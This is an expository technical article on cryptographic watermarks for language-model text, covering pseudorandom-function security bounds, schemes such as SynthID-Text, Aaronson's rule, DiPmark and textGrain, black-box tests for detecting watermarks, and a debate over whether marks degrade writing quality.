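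With 4-bit blocks, for example, there are 16 possible outputs. Five answers from a random function contain a repeat with probability almost exactly 1/2, and the lemma gives an upper bound of 20/32, or 0.625.

The bound is close to the truth because a test that looks for a repeated output has an advantage of more than a third at 2^(n/2) queries. This limit is called the birthday bound, after the puzzle about shared birthdays in a small group. Bellare and colleagues stress that it depends only on the block length. Triple-DES has a longer key than DES and resists attack better, but both have the same limit because both use 64-bit blocks, and an ideal cipher with blocks of that size would too.

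If no efficient observer making q queries can distinguish AES from a random permutation with an advantage above ε, then none can distinguish it from a random function with an advantage above ε + q(q − 1)/2ⁿ⁺¹, where n is the block size in bits. In Luby and Rackoff's theory, the block grows with the security parameter, so the second term is negligible and the distinction between PRPs and PRFs disappears. The distinction matters in practice, where the block size is fixed at 64 or 128 bits.

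### How many calls does a watermark make?

Some samplers need a random number for every token in the vocabulary each time they choose a token. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a rule in which the sampler uses the key, the seed context (the few preceding tokens) and each candidate token to compute a number r between 0 and 1. It then picks the candidate with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the candidate's probability. *Permute-and-Flip* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2024) uses as many random numbers but a different selection rule, and it too relies on a PRF for indistinguishability.

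The 35 vocabularies that Wang and Li surveyed have between 32,000 and 256,008 entries, and one, for the model Falcon3-1B-Base, has exactly 2¹⁷ = 131,072. Suppose a user collects 2²⁰ responses, about a million, from a model with this vocabulary, and each response is 2¹⁰ tokens long. If no seed context repeats, the sampler makes

2²⁰ × 2¹⁰ × 2¹⁷ = 2⁴⁷

cipher calls. With 128-bit blocks, the switching lemma bounds the user's extra advantage by about 2⁹⁴/2¹²⁹ = 2⁻³⁵, or one in 34 billion. With 64-bit blocks the formula gives 2⁹⁴/2⁶⁵ = 2²⁹, which guarantees nothing. The 64-bit bound reaches 1/2 after only 2³² calls, which is 32 responses.

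Samplers that need fewer numbers lose less. Inverse transform sampling, which extends the "river" and "lake" method to a whole vocabulary, needs one number per token. The method of Christ and colleagues writes each token as about 17 bits and needs one number per bit. The table gives the bounds for the same million responses.

| Random numbers per token | Cipher calls | Bound, 128-bit blocks | Bound, 64-bit blocks |
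|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2³⁰ | 2⁻⁶⁹ | 2⁻⁵ |
| 17 | about 2³⁴ | about 2⁻⁶¹ | no guarantee |
| 2¹⁷ | 2⁴⁷ | 2⁻³⁵ | no guarantee |

For a single user, only the calls behind that user's responses count. If many users pool their responses, or somebody collects them from the web, the count can approach all the calls the provider makes under one key. Suppose a provider serves about a billion (2³⁰) responses a day, at the same length and with one number per vocabulary item. That makes 2⁵⁷ calls a day. Even with 128-bit blocks, the bound is 2⁻¹⁵, or about one in 33,000, after one day and passes 1 after roughly six months.

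When the bound passes 1, the proof stops working, but the watermark does not necessarily become detectable. In the 64-bit example, a random function would produce about 2²⁹ repeated pairs among the user's 2⁴⁷ numbers, and the cipher would produce none. Anyone who could read the numbers would immediately notice the missing repeats, but the user sees only the 2³⁰ tokens that the sampler picked and cannot check the numbers behind them. The lemma no longer rules out an attack by this user, but it doesn't supply one. The four-round Feistel construction is worse off because Patarin's attack on it begins to work at about the point where the bound passes 1.

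### Keeping the guarantee at scale

Changing the key is the simplest remedy, but splitting q calls evenly among K keys reduces the total bound only by a factor of K, because each key still contributes (q/K)²/2ⁿ⁺¹. With a new key every day, the provider above would have a bound of about 1.1% after a year. To keep each key's share at 2⁻³⁵, it would have to change keys every 2²⁰ responses, or about every 84 seconds. A detector that does not know when a text was written must then try every key, and each try adds another chance of a false alarm. Some schemes need new keys for a different reason. *StealthInk* (2025) requires them because the supply of unused seed contexts shrinks as queries accumulate.

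A second remedy is for the sampler to keep only the first b bits of each n-bit output, so that different inputs can give the same result, as they should. According to *Pseudo-Random Permutations*, the loss is at most q × 2^(b/2)/2ⁿ, as long as q is below 2ᵇ. A third remedy is to encrypt the input under two independent keys and XOR the results. This doubles the number of cipher calls, and the loss is at most q/2ⁿ + n(q/2ⁿ)^(3/2). The table compares these bounds for AES, leaving out the advantage ε of attacks on the cipher itself.

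| Traffic under one key | Calls per cipher | Whole block | First 64 bits | XOR of two ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's million responses | 2⁴⁷ | 2⁻³⁵ | 2⁻⁴⁹ | 2⁻⁸¹ |
| Provider, one day | 2⁵⁷ | 2⁻¹⁵ | 2⁻³⁹ | 2⁻⁷¹ |
| Provider, one year | about 2^65.5 | no guarantee | too many calls for the theorem | about 2⁻⁶² |

Truncation does no harm, because a sampler rarely needs more than 64 bits of precision. The provider could use one key for 128 days before reaching the theorem's limit, at which point the bound would be 2⁻³².

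Bellare and colleagues propose deriving a new key from the input. In the simplest version, F(x) is the encryption of x under the key k′, where k′ is the encryption of x under the main key. They also let neighbouring inputs share a derived key, which would suit a watermark well because all 2¹⁷ candidates at one position in the text could share a key derived from the seed context. The birthday terms for the million responses would then add up to about 2⁻⁶⁵, although the proof would have to assume that AES stays secure under 2³⁰ derived keys at once. XORing the input x with its own encryption needs less computation, but it fails because an observer who knows x can remove it.

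Alternatively, the designer can use a function that is not a permutation on short blocks, such as the two keyed hash functions in ByteMark. Different inputs can then give the same output, so the design needs no switch from a permutation to a function. Bellare and colleagues thought cryptographers should design more such functions, but their own proposal started from block ciphers because so many good ones already existed.

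### Secret orders of the vocabulary

Watermarks also use permutations as secret orderings of the vocabulary. One family of schemes reshuffles the vocabulary for every token and uses the new order to change the token probabilities. Hu and colleagues called such a scheme unbiased if its probabilities, averaged over the secret shuffle, equal the model's own. *BiMark* (2025) restates and builds on this definition.

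*A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a scheme called DiPmark. The sampler lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1 in the shuffled order, giving each a length equal to its probability. It then chooses a number α, at most 1/2, removes the probability between 0 and α, and doubles the probability between 1 − α and 1. This makes tokens late in the order more likely, so the detector recomputes each order and checks whether late tokens appear too often.

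Suppose "river" has probability 0.6, "lake" has 0.4, and α = 1/2. If "river" comes first, it covers the line from 0 to 0.6. Only the stretch from 0.5 to 0.6 survives, and doubling its length gives "river" a new probability of 0.2. If "lake" comes first, it lies entirely in the removed half, from 0 to 0.5, so "river" has probability 1. The average of 0.2 and 1 is 0.6, the original probability of "river".

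This works for any vocabulary, because every order is as likely as its reverse. A token that covers the interval from a to b in one order covers 1 − b to 1 − a in the reverse. The rule multiplies the probability at any point x by 0, 1 or 2, and the multipliers at x and 1 − x add up to 2. Every token therefore keeps its original probability when averaged over an order and its reverse.

DiPmark is exact only on average over fresh shuffles. With one fixed order, the probability of "river" in the example would stay at either 0.2 or 1. Wu and colleagues therefore derive each shuffle from the key and the preceding tokens, and keep a log of used contexts so that a shuffle does not recur within a response. Their theorem also requires every possible order to be equally likely when the key is random. No practical key can achieve this exactly, because a vocabulary of 2¹⁷ tokens has about 2^2,040,000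 orders and a 128-bit key can select at most 2¹²⁸ of them. With a real key, the theorem's exact equality becomes a computational guarantee that depends on a PRF.

*PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this dependence on fresh shuffles. It derives one secret order from the key and uses it for every token. The sampler again lays the tokens along the line, but doesn't change their lengths. It computes a number u between 0 and 1 from the key and the context, and picks the token whose stretch contains u. If u is uniform, the probability of picking a token equals the length of its stretch, which is the same in every order. For example, the sampler picks "river" when u is below 0.6 if "river" comes first, and when u is at least 0.4 if "lake" comes first, so the probability is 0.6 either way.

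Sampling would stay exact even if the tokens were in a public, alphabetical order. The proof for PURA treats the order as fixed and uses only the pseudorandomness of u, so a poor shuffle could not distort the text. The order is kept secret so that an attacker with a similar model can't work out which stretch each token covers and choose the replacements that most damage the mark.

PURA also hides a message, such as a user number. The sampler shifts u along the line by an amount the message bits determine, wrapping around at 1, so the result is still uniform. To read the message, the verifier looks up each token's place in the secret order and estimates the token's stretch of the line with the same model or a smaller one from the same family. With a smaller model, Guo and colleagues recovered all 36 bits from 91.7% of 200-token texts. Their proof of undetectability covers only one response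 per key, because contexts that recur in different responses would reuse the same u.

An attacker can recover a fixed order if the random numbers are also fixed. Guo and colleagues cite an attack by Reynolds and colleagues on an earlier scheme that used one order and the same cyclic sequence of numbers for every text. The attack recovered both the order and the numbers, using a method similar to sorting a list by pairwise comparisons. It does not directly apply to PURA, whose numbers depend on the context.

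### Could a Feistel cipher shuffle the vocabulary?

A secret order is a permutation of a small set. The Luby-Rackoff construction can produce one, but its security proof covers too few queries at this size. The construction splits its input into equal halves, so it needs an even number of bits, and the smallest domain for a vocabulary of 2¹⁷ tokens is 2¹⁸. That domain would also hold all 35 vocabularies in Wang and Li's survey. Each half is then m = 9 bits long, and the main term of the four-round bound is q²/2⁹. At 23 queries this term exceeds 1 (23² = 529 and 2⁹ = 512) and the bound guarantees nothing, but a sampler needs the positions of all 131,072 tokens. Adding rounds would not extend the proof far enough, because its ceiling is near 2ᵐ queries, or about 512 here.

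An observer who could read the whole table could use parity to help tell the cipher from a random permutation. Any permutation can be built from a series of swaps, and the number of swaps for a given permutation is either always even or always odd. Each Feistel round on 9-bit halves takes an even number of swaps, so the whole cipher does too, while half of all permutations take an odd number. This test has an advantage of 1/2. It does not break a watermark, because outsiders never see the full secret order, but it shows how much structure a small Feistel cipher retains.

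Designers instead shuffle the list in memory. Starting from the last position, the program swaps the token there with one chosen at random from that position or any earlier one, then moves down one position and repeats. Truly random choices make every order equally likely, and if the choices come from a PRF, an outsider can tell the difference only by breaking the PRF. The finished table takes up 272 kibibytes. PURA shuffles once per key, while DiPmark shuffles once per token and so makes about as many PRF calls as Aaronson's rule.

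Small-domain ciphers are useful when a table would be too large to store. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) gives the example of format-preserving encryption, which can encrypt a credit card number as another valid card number. In *Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models* (2026), a cipher of this type turns "fever" into five other characters. It follows the FF1 design, which runs AES inside Feistel rounds. The paper says the cipher inherits its security from AES, but its security also depends on the size of the domain. There are only about 2³³ strings of five letters, digits and punctuation marks, so the four-round bound would stop guaranteeing security after a few hundred queries. FF1 uses more than four rounds, and confidence in it depends on failed attacks as well as on theorems.

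### When does the inverse matter?

Recovering a message that has passed through the permutation requires the cipher's inverse. *Leveraging Generative Models for Covert Messaging* (2021) explains how this can hide a message in ordinary-looking text. The method needs a program that can number all the texts in some format and find the number of any given text. The sender encrypts the message's number and sends the text with the encrypted number. The receiver finds the text's number and decrypts it.

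Recovering a hidden message does not always require running the cipher backwards. In counter mode, a standard way of using a cipher, the sender encrypts a counter and XORs the result with the message. The receiver encrypts the same counter and XORs again to recover the message. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reject and Report*, use the same principle in an image watermark that hides a description of the picture's content. The generator XORs the encoded description with a pseudorandom string computed from the image's index number, and hides the index in the same image. The detector recovers the index, recomputes the string and removes it. The generator must never use an index twice, because two descriptions masked by the same string would reveal their XOR. *SIGMark* (2026) describes a similar constraint on ChaCha20, a cipher that some image schemes use.

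A detector that only reports whether a watermark is present has no message to recover. It recomputes the pseudorandom numbers in the forward direction and checks whether the text fits them. One detector in *Mark My Words* (2023) does look up a token's position in a keyed order, which is technically an inverse, but a stored table gives that position without decryption.

Outsiders normally cannot make inverse queries either. They see text that the provider produced by running the cipher forwards, so an ordinary PRP is enough. The extra security of a strong PRP, for which Luby and Rackoff added the fourth round, would matter if a provider encrypted messages directly with a permutation and offered a public service that decrypted whatever it found in a submitted text. Each submission could then act as an inverse query.

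## Are the text watermarks in use today undetectable?

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all watermark text now, and none of them has published a proof that its watermark is undetectable over many prompts. Their methods usually preserve the model's probabilities only for a single token or response. This weaker guarantee may not hide the watermark from an outsider who gets the sampler to use the same seed context twice, because the pseudorandom numbers then repeat too.

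### Green lists

The best-known early scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, changes the probabilities directly. At each step:

1. The sampler combines the key with the preceding token, or the last few, to seed a pseudorandom function.
2. The function assigns a fraction γ of the vocabulary to a green list and the rest to a red list.
3. The sampler adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token. (A logit is the raw score from which the model computes a probability.)
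4. It draws the next token as usual.

Adding δ multiplies a green token's weight by e^δ, before the sampler rescales the weights to sum to 1. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues tested versions with δ = 2 and δ = 4 in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024). With δ = 2 the factor is about 7.4, so if "river" and "lake" are the only candidates, equally likely, and only "river" is green, its probability rises from 50% to 88%.

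The detector recomputes the lists and counts green tokens. If γ is 1/2, an unmarked text of 200 tokens contains about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7. A text with 140 is more than five standard deviations above that average.

Even averaged over all keys, this green-list scheme flattens the probability distribution of a single token. Suppose "river" has probability 0.9 and "lake" 0.1, and each is green half the time. If only "river" is green, its probability rises to 0.985. If only "lake" is green, the probability of "river" falls to 0.549. If the colours match, the probabilities don't change. The average for "river" is 0.83, below the original 0.9, because the probability of an already likely word can rise only slightly but can fall a lot.

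### Aaronson's rule

Scott Aaronson's rule, which he worked out at OpenAI in 2022, avoids this bias. The sampler computes a keyed number r_v between 0 and 1 for every candidate token v and picks the token with the largest r_v^(1/p_v), where p_v is the model's probability for v. Aaronson recalls in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* that his colleague Hendrik Kirchner implemented and tested the rule, but that OpenAI's leaders decided against using it, mostly because they feared losing customers to a competitor that didn't watermark.

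Suppose "river" has probability 0.6 and r = 0.5, while "lake" has probability 0.4 and r = 0.7. Raising each r to the power of 1/probability gives 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.31 for "river" and 0.7^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.41 for "lake", so the sampler picks "lake", which has the larger value. The sampler can pick an unlikely token, but only if its r is high enough to make up for its larger exponent.

To see why each token keeps its exact probability, treat the r values as independent and uniform. The result for v is at most x when r_v is at most x^(p_v), which has probability x^(p_v). All the other results are below x with probability x^(1 − p_v), because the exponents of the other tokens add up to 1 − p_v. The density of v's own result at x is p_v x^(p_v − 1). So

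Pr[v wins] = ∫₀¹ p_v x^(p_v − 1) · x^(1 − p_v) dx = ∫₀¹ p_v dx = p_v.

The winning token's r still tends to be high. For a token with probability p, r averages 1/(1 + p), which is 2/3 when p is 1/2 and falls to 1/2, the average for unmarked text, when p is 1. The detector recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − r). In unmarked text, each term averages 1. In marked text, a token with probability 1/k contributes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k on average, or 1.5 for a choice between two equally likely words. After 100 such choices, a marked text scores about 150, and an unmarked one about 100 with a standard deviation of 10. An unmarked text has about a six-in-a-million chance of reaching 150. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a watermark from Meta that builds on this rule, gives the exact distribution of scores for unmarked text, which a provider can use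 to set the false-alarm rate.

Computing the score doesn't require the prompt or the model's probabilities. One reader asked Aaronson how detection could work on an excerpt from the middle of an answer, since the model's probabilities depended on everything before it. Those probabilities influenced which token was chosen, but r depends only on the key, the token and the few tokens before it. If the start of the answer is cut off, the detector therefore loses only the first few terms of the sum.

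### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) presented in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, replaces the single comparison with a knockout tournament of m rounds:

1. The sampler draws 2ᵐ candidates from the model's distribution, using ordinary randomness. Likely tokens appear many times.
2. The key and the seed context give every token in the vocabulary m pseudorandom bits, one for each round.
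3. The candidates meet in pairs. In the first round, a token whose first bit is 1 beats a token whose first bit is 0, and a coin flip settles ties.
4. The winners meet again using their second bits, and so on. The sampler writes the token that wins the last round.

The detector recomputes the bits of each token in the text and checks whether more than half of them are 1s.

Software can apply the tournament without drawing all these candidates. Let G be the total probability of the tokens whose bit is 1 in a given round. The round then multiplies a token's probability by 1 + b − G, where b is the token's own bit. Hugging Face therefore distributes the method as a logits processor, a component that changes the model's scores before an ordinary draw, according to *Introducing SynthID Text*. Over random keys, b and G both average 1/2, so the factor 1 + b − G averages 1 and the token keeps its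 original probability on average. Every round uses new bits, so this holds for the whole tournament.

### Twenty draws from one seed context

An outsider can choose the prompt, though not the key. Suppose they send the same prompt 20 times, and it leaves "river" and "lake" equally likely as the next word. The seed context is the same each time, so Aaronson's rule computes the same r values and always picks the same word. Sampling without the watermark gives 20 identical words with probability 2 × 2⁻²⁰ = 2⁻¹⁹, or one in 524,288. An outsider who answers "marked" whenever all 20 words agree therefore has an advantage of 1 − 2⁻¹⁹.

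The repetition is even easier to see in longer answers. Sander and colleagues point out that under one key, the same prompt always produces exactly the same response. The numbers can also repeat within a response. If a phrase recurs, the rule may produce the same continuation again, and the model can get stuck in a loop.

The tournament keeps some randomness because it draws new candidates each time. In the two-word example, a round changes nothing if both words have the same bit. If only "river" has a 1, its probability rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)², for example from 1/2 to 3/4. If only "lake" has a 1, the probability of "river" falls from p to p². Over many rounds the probability moves towards 0 or 1, and the choice becomes almost fixed. The table gives the probability, averaged over keys, that 20 draws from one seed context all give the same word.

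| Sampler | All 20 words agree |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.0002% |
| Tournament, 1 round | 0.16% |
| Green list, δ = 2, γ = 1/2 | 4% |
| Tournament, 5 rounds | 20% |
| Aaronson's rule, choosing between two keys at random | 50% |
| Tournament, 30 rounds | roughly 90% |
| Aaronson's rule, one key | 100% |

More rounds give the detector more bits to count, but they also make the output more repetitive. Dathathri and colleagues used 30 rounds in their experiments. With that many rounds, the tournament's output in this example is barely more varied than that of Aaronson's rule. The row with two keys describes *TextSeal*, which picks one of its two keys at random for each token. Half the time both keys favour the same word, so the extra key adds no variety.

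### Masking, and three levels of distortion-freeness

SynthID-Text masks repeated seed contexts. Like DiPmark, it records the contexts it has used, and when one recurs, it samples with ordinary randomness instead of the watermark.

A record kept for a single response solves the problem completely if all 20 choices between "river" and "lake" occur in that response, for example in the refrain of a song. The first word is equally likely to be either one, averaged over keys, and the other 19 are independent random draws, so all 20 agree with probability 2⁻¹⁹. But if the outsider collects 20 separate responses, a record that starts empty each time does not help, and the provider would have to keep it from one response to the next.

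"Distortion-free" can therefore mean any of the following, from weakest to strongest:

- **One token.** For any preceding text, the probability of the next token, averaged over keys, equals the model's own probability. Aaronson's rule and the two-way tournament both satisfy this without masking.
- **One response.** For every prompt x and every complete response y, the probability that the marked model answers x with y, averaged over keys, equals the model's own probability of y. This requires masking within the response.
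- **Several responses.** For any K prompts, the joint probability of the K responses, averaged over one shared key, equals the product of the model's probabilities. This requires a record that covers all K responses.

These equalities assume truly random numbers, and with a pseudorandom function they hold only against efficient observers. Undetectability requires more than the third level at any fixed K, because the observer may send as many prompts as it has time for. A provider could keep a permanent record, but the record would grow with every response, and the mark would gradually disappear from text that uses common phrases. *TextSeal*'s main evaluations did not mask repeats, because Sander and colleagues consider them rare when the seed context is at least three tokens long. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary writing, but an observer can cause repeats deliberately.

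### How textGrain limits the key's influence

OpenAI's method, textGrain, leaves part of each choice to ordinary randomness by design. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe it as follows:

1. The key and the preceding tokens sort the vocabulary into B blocks, and the sampler adds up the model's probabilities in each block.
2. The key also gives each block a random score in each of m columns.
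3. The sampler fills in a table with B rows and m columns. Each row must add up to its block's probability and each column to 1/m. Subject to those sums, the sampler puts as much probability as it can where the scores are high, up to a limit called the entropy budget.
4. It selects a column, draws a block according to that column, and draws a token within the block in proportion to the model's probabilities.

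Each row's total is set so that a token's probability, averaged over the columns, equals the model's own. The budget limits how far the table may depart from one in which rows and columns are independent, and it equals a fraction β of the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. With β = 0 the table carries no watermark, and a larger β lets the key determine more of the choice of token.

In the "river" and "lake" example, each word has probability 1/2 and its own block, so the choice has one bit of entropy. If β is, for illustration, 1/2, the key may use half a bit. With two columns, the sampler can then give "river" a probability of 0.89 in one column and 0.11 in the other, which average to 1/2.

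The detector's formula uses the column number, so the key and the context must determine the column. A repeated seed context therefore brings back the same column, and all 20 draws give the same word about 10% of the time. A much better test for an observer is whether one word appears at least 15 times. That happens about 98% of the time with this watermark and 4% without it, an advantage of 0.94. So unless the sampler also masks repeats, the remaining randomness makes the watermark only slightly harder for an observer to detect.

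textGrain is also harder for the provider to detect than Aaronson's rule when only some of the marked tokens survive. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee study texts of n tokens in which a fraction n^(−p) of positions still carry the mark and the model's uncertainty at each position is about n^(−q). As n grows, with the number of columns and β fixed, a detector with the key can succeed with textGrain only if p + q < 1/2. With Aaronson's rule, 2p + q < 1 is enough. For n = 10,000 and q = 0.4, ignoring constant factors, textGrain needs about 40% of positions to survive and Aaronson's rule about 6%. They trace the loss to textGrain's small, fixed number of columns. Leftover randomness can't be the whole explanation, because they construct a toy scheme that preserves just as much entropy and remains detectable where textGrain is not.

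### Who marks text in late 2026

| Provider | Method | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Supported Claude models worldwide, including through the API |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible users in the EU; optional for API customers anywhere |

Google's use of the method predates the European rules, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both cite the EU's AI Act as their reason for watermarking. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says the company marks text everywhere because it has no durable way to limit the mark by region. Its support page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, lists models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. Text from six of the older models may not reliably carry the mark if a developer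 changes sampling settings such as the temperature, which controls how strongly the sampler favours likely tokens. Neither page gives the number of tournament rounds or the masking rule, so outsiders cannot tell which level of distortion-freeness Claude's mark reaches.

OpenAI announced its plans on 5 October 2026, with the European rollout to follow over several weeks. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI found textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures. OpenAI also plans to release the technology as open source, which would let researchers check the sampler but not the key. All three companies restrict who can use their detectors.

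### Testing a model from outside

Gloaguen and colleagues asked whether an ordinary customer could discover that a model carries a watermark. This customer has less access than the observer in the distinguishing game, with no unmarked copy of the model, no view of its probabilities and no control over the temperature. The researchers designed a separate statistical test for each of three families of watermark.

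To test for green lists, an observer asks the model to finish a sentence with a random word from a list of four fruits. The unfinished sentence begins with one of ten phrases, such as "I bought", and ends with a digit repeated many times. The repeated digit fills the seed context, so it alone determines which fruits are green. The observer collects 100 answers for each combination of phrase and digit, 9,000 in all for nine digits. An unmarked model may choose mangoes more often than other fruits, but that tendency should not depend much on the digit. The observer measures how strongly the choice of fruit depends on the digit, then shuffles the results 10,000 times to see how often a pattern that strong would arise by chance.

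The second test applies to schemes that use a fixed, secret sequence of random numbers for every response, starting from a random position. Such a scheme can give at most as many different answers to one prompt as the sequence has starting positions. The observer sends "This is the story of" 1,000 times and counts the distinct 50-token openings. An unmarked model should give about 1,000. A scheme with N starting positions should give

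N(1 − (1 − 1/N)¹⁰⁰⁰),

which is about 251 for N = 256 and 791 for N = 2,048.

A third test detects schemes that mask repeats, such as DiPmark, by exploiting the masking. The observer repeatedly asks the model to copy an unusual string of tokens and then choose between two fruits. The first request puts the string into the provider's record, so the model answers later requests without the watermark. The observer then waits for the provider to clear the record, or switches accounts, and asks again. If the fruits now appear in different proportions, the model is probably watermarked. Gloaguen and colleagues used 75 requests for each half of the comparison. The test can work even when all accounts share one record, unless the provider never clears it.

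On open Mistral and Llama models, each test gave a median p-value below 0.05 only when the model carried a watermark from the family that the test targets. (The p-value is the probability that an unmarked model would give a result at least that strong.) In those cases, the median was at most 0.02 for green lists and for DiPmark, and ranged from about one in 500,000 to far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for the fixed sequence. The tests cost less than $3, $0.30 and $0.10 respectively at the prices of the time. In further experiments, Gloaguen and colleagues found that their methods extend to SynthID-Text.

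The researchers then ran all three tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and found no watermark (the smallest p-value was 0.135). This is weak evidence that those models were unmarked, because the tests guarantee no particular detection rate and cover only three families of watermark. The Gemini result is also little evidence about SynthID-Text, because the researchers queried the model through its API, whereas Google has put that watermark in its consumer products. As of December 2026, no published test of this kind appears to have examined the watermarks now on Claude or ChatGPT.

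### Do these marks alter the writing?

In the largest quality test, Dathathri and colleagues at Google compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates for about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses. The watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. Anthropic cites this result and a controlled study in which human raters saw no difference. It also reports finding no effect on content, creativity or readability in its internal tests.

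John Gruber, who writes a widely read blog about Apple, was unconvinced. In his August 2026 Daring Fireball post, *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, he argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing and says he wants a model to choose the best word every time. He describes the watermark as a green list that makes some words a little more likely than others. He concludes that a mark that sometimes favours the worse word makes the text worse "by definition". He also dismisses the Gemini test because, he says, nobody gives a response a thumbs down for saying "bananas" where "pineapple" would have been slightly better.

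Aaronson replied on his blog that Gruber did not understand how models sample. He argued that there is no original text for the watermark to adulterate, because before sampling the text was "only ever a cloud of probabilities". He also wrote that an end user cannot tell pseudorandom choices from truly random ones.

Gruber's argument is correct for green lists, which lowered the probability of "river" from 0.9 to 0.83 on average in the earlier example. It is wrong for Aaronson's rule and the two-way tournament, where increases and decreases in the better word's probability cancel out exactly over keys. His demand for the best word every time is an objection to random sampling, which unmarked models also use. Google may be partly to blame for the confusion, because the company page Gruber quotes says that SynthID "adjusts these probability scores" without adding that the adjustments cancel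 out over keys. In a follow-up post, quoted by a commenter on Aaronson's blog, Gruber accepted that a scheme might change only the source of randomness but still thought it highly unlikely that this would leave the meaning intact.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a coarse measure and could easily miss a slight loss of precision. The mathematics gives a stronger reason for confidence than any survey could. If a scheme is distortion-free for one response and its pseudorandom function is secure, then marked responses cannot be worse than unmarked ones on average, over keys, by any measure that a computer can evaluate efficiently.

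Aaronson's reply is accurate for a user who reads one response to each prompt, but too broad for a user who asks the same question repeatedly, because his rule under one key would give that user the same answer every time. He acknowledges the difference indirectly in his post, by crediting Christ and colleagues with improving his scheme to achieve "true cryptographic indistinguishability". Repetition can also affect quality. Someone who asks for a cat name in ten separate chats wants ten different names, but a provider that keeps one key for a year may steer everyone who asks towards the same one.

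Anthropic's analogy for its watermark has the same limit. It compares the mark to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi, starting at a random place, instead of rolling a die. The players would notice nothing unusual in a single game, but someone with a record of the moves who knew the digits of pi could later work out that the game had probably used them. If every game started from the same digit, which is equivalent to a seed context repeating under one key, the players would soon notice that the moves were repeating.

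## How can a text watermark stay hidden from someone who tries unlimited prompts?

Outsiders can expose the watermarks of Aaronson's rule and SynthID-Text by making the sampler reuse a seed context, which produces the same pseudorandom numbers again. A sampler can prevent this by giving each response its own identifier and computing the numbers from the key and the identifier. The detector then needs the identifier too. If the provider used a counter, it would have to store the count, and the detector would have to try every value. A long random identifier needs no storage, but printing it in the response would leave a visible mark.

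In the scheme by Christ and colleagues, the generator samples normally until the text contains enough randomness that the same opening will almost certainly never occur again. It then uses that opening as the seed for the rest of the response, and the detector can read the seed from the text.

### Empirical entropy

The generator needs a measure of how much random choice a text contains. The empirical entropy of a response x is

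Hₑ(x) = −log₂ Pr[the model answers the prompt with x] = −log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₂ − … − log₂ pₙ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token with probability 1/2 adds one bit, a token with probability 1/8 adds three, and a certain token adds nothing. The same sum over part of a response gives the entropy of that part.

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for the text of the Gettysburg Address. The speech has about 270 words. If each word is one token with probability 0.999, the empirical entropy is 270 × 0.00144, or about 0.39 bits, and the model produces exactly this text 76% of the time. In a freely written passage of the same length, half the words might have probability 1/2 and the other half 1/8. That passage would have an empirical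 entropy of 135 × 1 + 135 × 3 = 540 bits, and the model would write it with probability 2⁻⁵⁴⁰.

The average of Hₑ over all possible responses is the model's ordinary (Shannon) entropy, but this average can be high even when most responses cannot carry a mark. A model that ends its response immediately 99% of the time and otherwise writes 10,000 random bits has an average entropy above 100 bits, yet 99% of its responses are empty. The scheme therefore measures Hₑ for the text that the model actually wrote. Christ and colleagues measured the responses of popular models and confirmed that Hₑ grows roughly in proportion to length in natural language.

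### How the generator works

The generator represents each token as a string of about 17 bits and chooses the bits one at a time. Suppose the codes for "river", "lake", "sea" and "pond" are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and their probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first bit is 0 with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. If the first bit is 0, the second is 0 with probability 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.4, so "river" keeps both its probability and its empirical entropy.

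The generator then follows these steps, where λ is the security parameter and F is a pseudorandom function (PRF) under the secret key:

1. It draws each bit with ordinary randomness and adds minus log₂ of that bit's probability to a running total.
2. When the total reaches λ, it takes all the bits so far as the seed r.
3. For each later position i, it computes u = F(r, i), a number between 0 and 1. It writes 1 if u is at most p, the model's probability that this bit is 1, and otherwise writes 0.

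If λ is 128 and tokens average two bits of entropy, the seed takes up about 64 tokens. A response that ends before its total entropy reaches λ bits has no watermark.

The seed's variable length keeps the watermark hidden from an observer who chooses the prompts. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, a repeated digit filled the seed context and so determined the green list. In this scheme, forced digits add almost no entropy, so the generator keeps sampling until it has gathered 128 bits of entropy from freer choices. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest a simpler version for other watermarks, which would switch off the mark whenever the preceding few tokens have too little entropy. They also noted in 2024 that the full scheme lacked experimental validation and might generate text too slowly to be practical.

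### Why the mark stays hidden

As in the Luby-Rackoff proof, the first step replaces F with a truly random function. The generator uses F only by giving it inputs and reading its outputs, so the replacement changes the observer's advantage by at most ε, the largest advantage of any efficient attack on F.

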